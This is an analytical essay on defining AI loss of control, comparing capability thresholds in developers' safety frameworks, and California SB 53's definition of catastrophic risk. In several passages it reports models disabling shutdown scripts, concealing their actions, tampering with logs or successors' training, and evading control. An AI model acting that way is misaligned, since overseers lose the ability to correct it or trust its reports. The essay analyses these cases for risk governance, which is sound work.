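If the definition of loss of control includes harm, nobody has to argue that loss of control would be harmful, but anyone arguing that it could happen has to show that the whole sequence could happen, including the damage. If the definition leaves harm out, the damage needs its own argument, which is easy to forget. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 wording on the grounds that it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks. The wording contains no such limit, and a footnote in the paper concedes that people could lose control permanently without extinction or catastrophe, and might end up marginalised instead.

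### What Apollo's three degrees measure

Stix and colleagues hoped to get past the disagreement by grading loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions from policy documents, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate the cost.

They wanted to plot these on two axes. Severity is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt, which includes both stopping the AI from doing more and stopping whatever it has already set off, such as an epidemic. The result is three degrees:

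- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, which is a 2011 US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard to contain, though possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, including pandemics, a war and failures of infrastructure.
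- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios fall here, and in all four humanity dies out.

Stix and colleagues found persistence too hard to estimate separately, so they used each scenario's economic impact as its value on both axes of their graph. All 12 points therefore fall on one diagonal line, and the graph shows only the cost of the damage.

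So the scheme grades the consequences of loss of control. The first half of persistence, the difficulty of stopping the AI, would have measured control itself, but it was dropped in favor of cost. The agent that sits on thousands of servers doing nothing would count as a deviation, although nobody will ever control it again. A trading agent that lost $2 billion in a minute before somebody switched it off would count as a bounded case.

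The method also excluded the cases that would show whether losing control is bad in itself. Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature", and their last filter removed any scenario without a calculable cost. They admit that economic impact is an imperfect stand-in and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives, but these would also miss the loss of self-government. A severity scale from the research group MIT FutureTech avoids the problem by grading different harms separately. Its top level includes both more than a million deaths and "authoritarian lock-in", regardless of the economic effect.

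### A mechanism or a hazard?

On the simplest reading, loss of control is a mechanism. It is bad only because of the deaths or damage it leads to, just as a lorry's brake failure is bad only if the lorry hits something. This reading fits the idle agent on its servers, and it means that anyone who predicts a disaster must say how it would come about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out one such route. Something goes wrong with an AI system or its use, the effects reach the real world and spread, people fail to stop them, a catastrophe follows, and nobody recovers from it. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

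Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take a similar approach in proposing warning levels from 0 to 5. Levels 1 to 3 cover only model behavior, first in research and then in deployment. Measurable harm first appears at level 4, and harm at scale at level 5.

Engineers are more likely to call loss of control a hazard. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe this as the more common view. If someone's well-being depends on a system working correctly and nobody controls it any more, the situation is hazardous even while the system works. STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents, treats safety as keeping a system within set limits.

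In practice, people need to know less to act on a hazard than to act on a mechanism. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart without predicting which two would collide. Similarly, an engineer can require that operators always be able to stop an AI agent, even before working out what the agent would do if they couldn't. That seems to be an advantage when the system is new and hard to predict.

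The hazard reading covers too much. In STAMP, any system that leaves its safe limits has escaped control, so every accident is a loss of control. Barrett and colleagues analyze an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to spot bomb plots in chat messages. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. Control can fail because the agent deceives its supervisors or because they miscalculate its error rate. Covering both causes is useful to the agency, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to list loss of control beside bioweapons as a separate risk, because a model that gave a terrorist a recipe for a pathogen would also have left its safe limits.

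Losing control of an AI can also make people safer, at least on one occasion. In another of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, operators lose control when an AI refuses a command because obeying would put the system in a dangerous state. An engineer would probably still call this loss of control a hazard, since the AI might be wrong the next time.

It can be hard to say when the hazard begins. A 2026 essay that borrows the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, describes loss of control as a breach at one level of oversight that then escalates to others. For example, an agent might tamper with the logs its deployer relies on, and AI-assisted lobbying might then weaken the regulator that oversees the deployer. There may be a point of no return, but it could pass unnoticed. A narrower hazard is easier to handle. A developer can test whether any operator can stop an agent within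 a minute, but not whether humanity has lost control.

### Self-direction as something to protect

The third reading is that loss of control is itself a harm, whatever its consequences. Barrett and colleagues attribute one version to Francesca Gomez, in which losing control over an AI is a psychological harm that needs preventing regardless of other consequences. This looks weak as a general account, because people who never notice that they have lost control suffer no distress, and neither do people who are glad to be rid of the responsibility.

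A stronger version starts from the idea that people's ability to run their own lives is an asset, but it has to distinguish which kind of control has value. Chin and colleagues summarize Sven Nyholm as arguing in 2022 that self-control is usually good, whereas control over others, as in slavery, is not. If that is right, control over AI systems isn't worth having for its own sake. What matters is whether people can still direct their own affairs, which Chin and colleagues think might be possible without directly controlling the AI.

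The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this asset autonomy and discusses it separately from loss of control. It defines autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, meaning that people can set goals reflecting their own values and act on them. Its section on loss of control covers only the *active* kind, in which AI systems undermine human control. It discusses the *passive* kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control, partly under risks to human autonomy. So Bengio and colleagues treat active loss of control as a malfunction and discuss some of the passive kind as damage to something people value.

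It is less clear whether the asset is an ability or its use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, judges disempowerment by outcomes. If an AI assistant steers someone into submitting a public comment that doesn't reflect their values, that person is disempowered in that situation, even though they could have written a different one. By this standard, a society could keep every legal power to overrule its machines and still be disempowered because it never used those powers. For Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, delegation isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people can realistically take their decisions back.

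### Disempowerment without a disaster

The harm reading matters most if people could lose control without an attack or a planned AI takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that they could, because incentives within the economy, culture and the state could lead each of them to stop serving human preferences. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to worry about what workers want.

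In the extreme case, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people can no longer understand or influence what happens around them. AI systems would produce most culture, for example, increasingly for each other and faster than people could follow. People would still consume some of it but would no longer shape it.

Gradual disempowerment differs a little from the accumulative risk described by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose 2025 paper *Two types of AI existential risk* contrasts it with decisive risk. As Barrett and colleagues apply the terms, a decisive loss of control is a quick and open takeover, while an accumulative one builds up as AI adds threats and weaknesses to society, until something triggers the loss of control. An accumulative catastrophe can therefore end with a sudden event, even a violent one, which gradual disempowerment doesn't require.

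Whether loss of control is sudden or gradual doesn't settle whether it is a harm, because the distinction only describes how it happens. People might live comfortably after a quick takeover or go extinct after a slow one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as two of six risks and traces each from hazard to harm. Separating them is reasonable for planning safeguards, since a plan for shutting down a rogue agent does little about a slow shift in who makes decisions. But it leaves open whether the resulting harm has to be something other than the loss of control itself.

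### A comfortable world that people no longer govern

People could be healthy, housed and entertained after control has drifted completely to AI systems. They would hold elections, but AI systems would decide what gets built, who receives what and which laws take effect, and nobody would have any realistic way to change this.

If loss of control is only a way that harm comes about, then nothing bad has happened when people lose control and no harm follows. Someone who holds this view can still object if people become bored or lonely, but they would count the boredom or loneliness as the harm and the loss of control as its cause.

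On the hazard reading, the world is in danger because its comfort depends on systems that nobody could correct if they changed. If the systems had a 1 per cent chance each year of starting to harm people, and the years were independent, the chance of this happening at least once in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. People who still governed themselves would face harmful changes too, but they could reverse some of them. So even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to avoid such a world.

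If loss of control is itself a harm, people in the comfortable world have already been harmed. In a 2024 paper summarised by Chin and colleagues, Adam Bales distinguished three ways AI could disempower people. It could dominate them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by taking the key role in deciding humanity's future. People in the comfortable world may not be incapacitated, but they are plainly disenfranchised.

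Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this case. They list permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint beside extinction and irreversible collapse, and say that it could come with survival and prosperity. An older example comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who, as Bales (2025) notes, counts a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. But people presumably suffer in a dystopia, so a defender of the mechanism reading can agree with Ord.

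If harm includes lost political freedom, as it must for a rigged election to count as a harm, then the comfortable world contains a harm. It seems sensible to list losing control of an AI system as a hazard and people's permanent loss of self-government as a harm. Some safety analyses of frontier AI already list loss of human agency among their losses, which is compatible with some laws listing a model's evasion of control as a danger.

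### What an argument for AI risk then has to show

If loss of control is a way that harm comes about, an argument that it could be catastrophic needs at least three premises: that people could lose control of powerful AI systems, that those systems would then do something terrible, and that nobody would stop them in time. An argument about extinction also has to explain why any survivors would not recover.

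The second premise tends to get the least attention. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control: AI systems have the necessary capabilities, they are disposed to use those capabilities against human control, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. These conditions mostly support the first premise. Only the third also affects how much damage would follow, since a system that runs a power grid can do more harm than a customer service chatbot.

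The usual defence of the second premise, which Sienicki and Sienicki take from Joseph Carlsmith, is that resources and continued operation help with almost any aim. A capable system whose aims conflict with people's might therefore take what people need, though it doesn't follow that every capable system would. Another defence is that systems also malfunction, which requires no conflicting aims. Stix and colleagues expect that malfunctions might occur even if someone found a way to prevent misalignment.

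If loss of control is read as a hazard, we only have to show that it would lead to harm under bad conditions, not that those conditions are likely. Showing this is enough to justify keeping an off switch, but not to claim that catastrophe is probable.

The harm reading replaces the second premise with a premise about value, that it is bad for people to lose the power to govern themselves even if they live just as well without it. Ranking this loss anywhere near extinction also requires the loss to be very bad and permanent.

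There are decent objections to that premise. People hand over control all the time, to pilots, surgeons and central bankers, and are usually better off for it. Most citizens have little influence over their governments, and Chin and colleagues cite an argument that humanity cannot lose control it never had. The best reply is that people can dismiss a central banker or vote out a government, even if they rarely do, but in the comfortable world they can't take back control. This makes permanence an essential part of the harm.

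People who treat loss of self-government as a harm also have to say whose self-government counts. Chin and colleagues point out that one group can be in control while another has lost it. If a few people ruled everyone else through perfectly obedient AI systems, "humanity" would in a sense still be in charge. Anyone who thinks that world is as bad as rule by machines values self-government for people in general, and should count a human dictatorship as the same harm.

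An argument goes wrong if it treats loss of control as a way that harm comes about in one step and as a harm in itself in another. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collect cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts or concealed what they were doing. These cases are evidence that people can lose control of an AI system, but the claim that losing control is terrible in itself concerns people's power over their own future. Anyone who uses these cases to support that claim still has to explain how a system that resists being switched off would come to govern the people who tried to switch it off.

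## Why do developers' safety frameworks sort risks by capability, and is that a mistake?

Developers sort risks by capability mainly because a model's abilities are the only factor in AI harm that they can measure before anyone gets hurt. This is a sensible way to decide when to add safeguards, but it is a mistake to treat a capability level as a measure of expected harm, because the same ability can lead to enormous damage or none.

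### What four developers track

Of the four developers compared here, only Meta claims to start from outcomes. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) lists eight catastrophic outcomes in three domains. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has three "Tracked Categories". The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and models that might undermine human control.

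OpenAI's categories may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework after a model called Astra came close to the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using that level in September, when it decided that Astra had reached "Critical".

| Developer | Category | What the category names |
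|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Mechanism: help for people with basic technical training |
| | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Mechanism, with COVID-19 as a yardstick for the harm |
| | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Hazard: a system with enough access and skill for sabotage |
| | Automated research and development | Mechanism |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical capabilities | Mechanism |
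| | Cybersecurity capabilities | Mechanism |
| | AI self-improvement capabilities | Mechanism |
| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Mechanism, loosely tied to severe harm |
| | Harmful manipulation | Both |
| | AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control | Mechanism |
| Meta | Three cybersecurity outcomes | Both: an attack or fraud, together with casualties or financial loss |
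| | Three chemical and biological outcomes | Mechanism: people obtaining or developing weapons |
| | Two loss-of-control outcomes | Hazard: nobody can evaluate or monitor the system |

Most of these categories fail the test for a harm. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent, but never does, leaves no one worse off. This is especially clear in OpenAI's wording, which presents each category as an ability with good and bad uses. For example, OpenAI expects biological and chemical capabilities to lead to discoveries and cures, but also to make weapons easier to build.

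Anthropic's third threshold depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. If a government connected enough of its systems to a model, the model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

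Lists of mechanisms are hard to compare across companies. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about cyberattacks, while the other three developers all have a category for them. If a malicious user blacked out a region with a model's help, the case would fit a category at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta but not at Anthropic, which says it handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social impacts. This doesn't show that Anthropic cares less about power grids, since none of the four developers has a category for power grids.

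Even a single company can have two different lists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, covers cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The three categories in its *Preparedness Framework* include self-improvement but not manipulation or loss of control. The *Preparedness Framework* also has "research" categories for some related abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), these include whether a model can conceal what it can do, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent a shutdown. Both documents cover the same company's models, so the lists presumably differ because they serve different purposes.

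### Automated research, a mechanism with no harm attached

Automated research and development is the clearest case of a pure mechanism. If AI systems did all of Anthropic's research next year and nothing else followed, the only people worse off might be the researchers they replaced. Anthropic tracks this ability because faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly, so it resembles a risk factor more than a step on any one pathway.

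Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the work, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power (hardware and algorithmic efficiency combined) by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

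Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing the doubling or expecting it. In November 2026, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. That month, the evaluation group METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

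Anthropic therefore crossed a threshold before anyone was hurt, based on a forecast. An early warning is supposed to work this way, but it doesn't specify what the company should protect or from whom. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry partly fill this gap. Under them, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that neither users nor malicious employees will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, and that AI models are unlikely to cause it on their own. So although the threshold is defined by a mechanism, the safeguards are judged by the likelihood of harm.

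That standard is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The first version of the policy was stricter. It specified the safeguards required at each capability level, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level, as the research centre GovAI describes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

### How Meta works back from outcomes

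In its first framework, Meta (2025) took a different approach, arguing that capabilities change as the technology develops, whereas the outcomes people want to prevent tend to last. It also wanted to avoid treating a model as dangerous merely because it had a particular capability.

The current version has the same basic design. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome. For example, AI could make it much easier or cheaper to launch a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta then describes a threat scenario that might be enough to produce that outcome. In this case, a model helps someone break into a network with typical security, perhaps to demand a ransom, with much less time or money than they would need without frontier AI.

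Next, Meta identifies the abilities that the scenario requires, which it calls enabling capabilities. They include planning and carrying out an intrusion without triggering the alarms, and writing malicious software that evades common detection tools. Meta then tests for them, beginning with simple hacking puzzles. If the model's chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten attempts is below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and requires no further tests of this kind. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and gives the model harder tests. Meta would confirm that rating if, for example, the model completed a break-in to a realistic corporate network without setting off any standard defences.

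In the last step, the threshold determines what Meta does. Meta can deploy a model with moderate risk, but it can deploy one with high risk only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. A model reaches the critical level if developing it further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if releasing it could enable an otherwise impossible scenario that no safeguard would prevent. In that case, Meta continues development only if it can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

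Meta's procedure starts with casualties and money, but it mostly measures what a model can do. Meta doesn't say how many casualties count as "large-scale" or how much money counts as "significant". In the scenario above, a model's rating depends on how well it hacks, much as it would at OpenAI. Starting from outcomes still affects which abilities Meta tests, because each test has to correspond to a scenario, but it doesn't produce an estimate of harm.

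### Is a break-in an outcome?

It is easy to mistake a mechanism for an outcome, as the first framework shows. The first catastrophic outcome on Meta's 2025 list was the "automated end-to-end compromise" of a well-protected corporate network, meaning that AI carries out the break-in from first entry to final goal.

As with any security breach, most of the damage comes from what the intruder does next. Meta's scenario mentioned two possibilities: holding the network to ransom and stealing the company's most important trade secrets. How bad either would be depends on the victim. A ransomware attack could kill patients if it shut down a chain of hospitals, but at a games studio it would only delay a release.

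Meta was supposed to be listing catastrophes for the world, and had said that a catastrophic outcome must have large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. The theft of one company's designs would hardly qualify, so by Meta's own criteria the break-in was a mechanism. A company's security team could still reasonably call it a loss, because the team's job is to protect the network.

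In April 2026, Meta corrected this by making the first cybersecurity outcome require casualties or financial loss. It did the same for the second, which covers finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and had previously required only that attackers do so before defenders could fix them. This seems to me the most important change for this question, though Meta's change log doesn't mention it. It also suggests that Meta was only partly right about outcomes being durable. The original wording of both lasted only 14 months, probably because it described methods of attack rather than what people could lose.

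The change log describes a new test for whether a model is too dangerous. In 2025, a model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Now it's usually enough that the model would "substantially contribute" to one, meaning it would be a material factor. The new test is stricter because a criminal who could manage with other tools might still find a model very useful.

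Meta softened its responses at the same time, changing "Stop development" to "Develop with mitigations" and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 version also let Meta proceed once it had found adequate safeguards. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the changes, called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". That description is fair for the test, but it does not obviously apply to the responses.

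The other two domains still list mechanisms or hazards as outcomes. The chemical and biological outcomes are that unskilled people obtain known weapons and that skilled people obtain or invent worse ones. Nobody is worse off until someone uses the weapons, but the intended harm is obvious enough that the shorthand causes little confusion.

Loss of control, which Meta added in 2026, is a more deliberate exception. Its two outcomes are losing the ability to evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour during operation. Meta explains that many of the eventual harms can't be foreseen, but many of the pathways to them pass through the same few failures. An engineer would recognise these failures as hazards, and Meta's explanation is a good reason to list them. But Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow once an AI system stopped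 performing as intended, which is the premise that arguments about loss of control most often leave undefended.

The clearest harm among Meta's outcomes is "Large scale death, physical injury, or property damage" caused by the operation of physical systems. The examples include drone swarms and AI that runs water treatment plants or power grids. Meta calls this a sample outcome and hasn't yet given it a working threshold because it considers the available tests too immature.

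### The case for sorting by capability

The best argument for sorting risks by capability is that a developer can measure an ability in advance. Nobody can count the deaths from an engineered epidemic that hasn't happened, and a framework meant to prevent one can't wait for that data. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* makes measurability a condition for tracking a capability, along with the risk being plausible, severe, net new (not already possible without the technology) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's four criteria are almost the same but leave out "measurable". Meta does require a scenario that it can simulate, which covers much of the same idea.

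Capabilities can be hard to measure, however. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and July 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Still, measuring capabilities seems easier than estimating how many people would die in an attack that nobody has attempted.

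Developers can also limit the risk from a model's abilities. They can hold the model back, filter its answers, limit who may use it or guard its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A framework that started from harms, such as people freezing in a blackout, would soon lead to measures that developers can't take, such as vaccinating a city or putting a generator in every hospital. Those are the job of governments and utilities, and the developer would still need to know which of its models required a filter.

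Different mechanisms also need different safeguards, even when the final harm is the same. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a high level of biological or chemical capability at OpenAI triggers security controls and, if the model is released outside the company, safeguards against misuse. A high level of cyber capability probably also triggers safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company.

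Anthropic relied on similar reasoning in May 2025, when it decided that one of its security standards need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. For the weapons threshold, the main worry was large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. For automated research, the worry was a model sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft. Anthropic couldn't have reached either conclusion from the size of the harm alone.

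A single ability can also lead to many harms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says Astra is the first model the company rates Critical for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It makes more sense to test such an ability once and put strong safeguards on it than to repeat the work for every possible victim.

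Developers who sort risks by capability may still have thought about harm. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, says that threat modelling typically begins with the most severe potential outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Analysts can look for these in past catastrophes, such as the NotPetya attack of 2017. If developers do this, their capability categories come at the end of an analysis that started with harm. Outsiders can't easily check that, because a published category seldom includes the steps that led to it.

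### What a capability level leaves out

The main objection is that developers use capability as a stand-in for risk without connecting it to the likelihood or severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues say that emerging practices for frontier AI are often misaligned with established risk management, which considers both likelihood and severity. Capability thresholds are a good example of this misalignment.

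A simplified formula for terrorists who use a model to make a weapon shows what is missing:

extra deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose there are two attempts a year, the model raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. We should then expect 2 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 400 extra deaths a year on average. If a successful attack would kill only 100 people, the figure falls to 4, although the model is exactly as capable. A capability test provides evidence about the middle term. The first term depends on how many people want to do this and can get access to the model, and the third on the weapon, the target and the public health system. (The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, when a helpful model might encourage more people to try.)

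Developers have to assume something about the other two terms to decide where to put the threshold, but they rarely state the assumption. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 gives a rough idea of severity. Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", which is the right quantity, but doesn't put a number on it.

A threshold can also be set in the wrong place. Anthropic's first policy had one for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and acquire resources without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic demoted it to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. The company said it had adopted the threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the level of ability it first considered required stronger safeguards. In effect, it had chosen the ability before working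 out how it would lead to harm. That was probably still better than having no threshold, but it shows that the choice of ability needs its own justification.

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted each company first to set a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. The company should then choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a matching level of protection. Finally, it should use a model of how the harm could occur to show that the protection keeps the risk within the tolerance.

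This scheme would keep capability thresholds and add what they lack, but no company came close to meeting it. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining a risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

| Part of the assessment | Median score | Score for combining the best practice of all 12 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
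| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 per cent. The middle column of the table gives the typical company's score, and the last column gives the score a company could get by copying its competitors' best commitments. The last column is lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance. This suggests that companies can't solve the problem just by copying each other.

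These scores have several limitations. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the companies wrote, not what they did, and checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. They also point out that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. The risk identification score doesn't measure whether companies' categories are harms or mechanisms, because it combines several things, including how companies look for unknown risks, on which most scored near zero. The most important limitation is that the assessment dates from December 2025, before version 3 of Anthropic's policy and Meta's revision, and both companies might score differently now.

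In its new risk reports, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Meta now explains that it has not yet set a nuclear threshold because the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, which a model can't supply. Meta also acknowledges that its criteria exclude some catastrophic harms, such as those that unfold gradually or that people could partly repair, and says it handles them through other processes.

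### Whether ability leads to harm

People can partly find out by experiment how much a model's abilities increase harm. Models did well on written biology tests long before anyone knew whether they could help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Participants attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic code.

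About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet group, which was not a significant difference. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though this could have been chance.

The result still matters for capability thresholds, because a high score on a written test need not mean a large increase in the chance of success in the formula above. Someone who knew only the models' scores on biology tests might have expected a large effect, but the trial found no clear one. Using a pipette, keeping cells alive and noticing contamination are partly manual skills, which reading instructions may not teach.

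This is little reassurance now, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, although in November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel ones. A better model might explain a failed experiment from a photograph, or notice a beginner's mistake before it ruined a week's work. Only another trial with current models could show how much that helps.

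The change is easier to see in cybersecurity, where testers don't need a laboratory. In April 2026, a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. In December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

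The institute sees this as evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating, and it is strong evidence of the models' ability. But the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. An attacker targeting a real company would have to get past the AI developer's filters and the company's security staff. The damage would also depend on the target, for example whether it was a video game company or a hospital.

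## How do laws define catastrophic AI risk?

California and New York define catastrophic AI risk as large-scale harm caused in one of a few listed ways, so their definitions combine a harm with a mechanism. The European Union has one list of what could be harmed and another of how the harm could happen, and attaches different duties to each list.

### The conditions in SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act became law in September 2025 and is better known by its bill number, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text. The law covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The core of its definition has three parts, and all of them must hold:

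catastrophic risk = large enough harm **and** a single incident **and** a listed kind of model behaviour

The harm is large enough if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or if property damage exceeds $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would qualify. Forty deaths and $900 million of damage would not, because people and property have separate limits. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. A rigged election doesn't count either, because the definition doesn't cover loss of political freedom.

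The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These are all mechanisms, and SB 53's definition also requires the deaths or the damage. A model that escaped its developer's control and then did nothing would not meet it.

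The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the developer must "materially contribute" to the harm by developing, storing, using or releasing the model. The law excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government and from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. If a model repeated a nerve gas recipe from a public website, for example, the resulting deaths would fall outside the definition.

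Most of the law's duties depend on this definition. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must cover their capability thresholds, and summarise their assessments of those risks whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These duties don't apply to a risk that fails any one of the definition's conditions, no matter how many people it could kill.

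### The same deaths by different routes

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks the power grid and causes a blackout that kills 120 people. This case fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because enough people died in a single incident, and the law's list of covered conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks.

Now suppose a hacker used the same model to plan the same attack and approved every step. The same people die, but on a plain reading the case no longer fits the law's definition, because a human was overseeing the model. The definition covers a model's help with a chemical weapon but not with a cyberattack. This gap may shrink as models do more of the work, since an attacker who can leave everything to the model has less reason to supervise it.

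An accident would probably not fit either. If an agent running the grid misjudged the load and switched off the wrong lines, it would not have carried out an attack or evaded anyone's control. A human operator who made the same mistake would not normally be guilty of murder.

Finally, suppose that a gang used its agent to attack 40 small hospitals separately over a year, killing three people in each attack. The total is still 120 deaths and the route is on the list, but no single incident comes near the limit. The gang could be prosecuted for murder either way, but the difference affects whether the model's developer had to assess the risk beforehand.

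Legislators created two of these gaps late in the drafting. The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July (*SB 53*, 2025) had a separate list of dangerous capabilities, including the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". It also covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". It would therefore have covered both the supervised attack and the gang's campaign, although its threshold was more than 100 people instead of 50. The legislature later removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so it would now be hard to argue that 40 attacks are one incident.

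The rules for reporting incidents are broader in one respect. Developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering that loss of control of a frontier model has caused even one death or injury. The state might therefore learn of some of the hospital attacks. But the law doesn't define loss of control, and an agent that does what a gang tells it to do is arguably under the gang's control.

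### The European Union's three lists

The EU's term is "systemic risk". The AI Act sets the binding obligations, and the Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, has three lists that separate much of what SB 53 combines.

| List | Contents | Kind of thing | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
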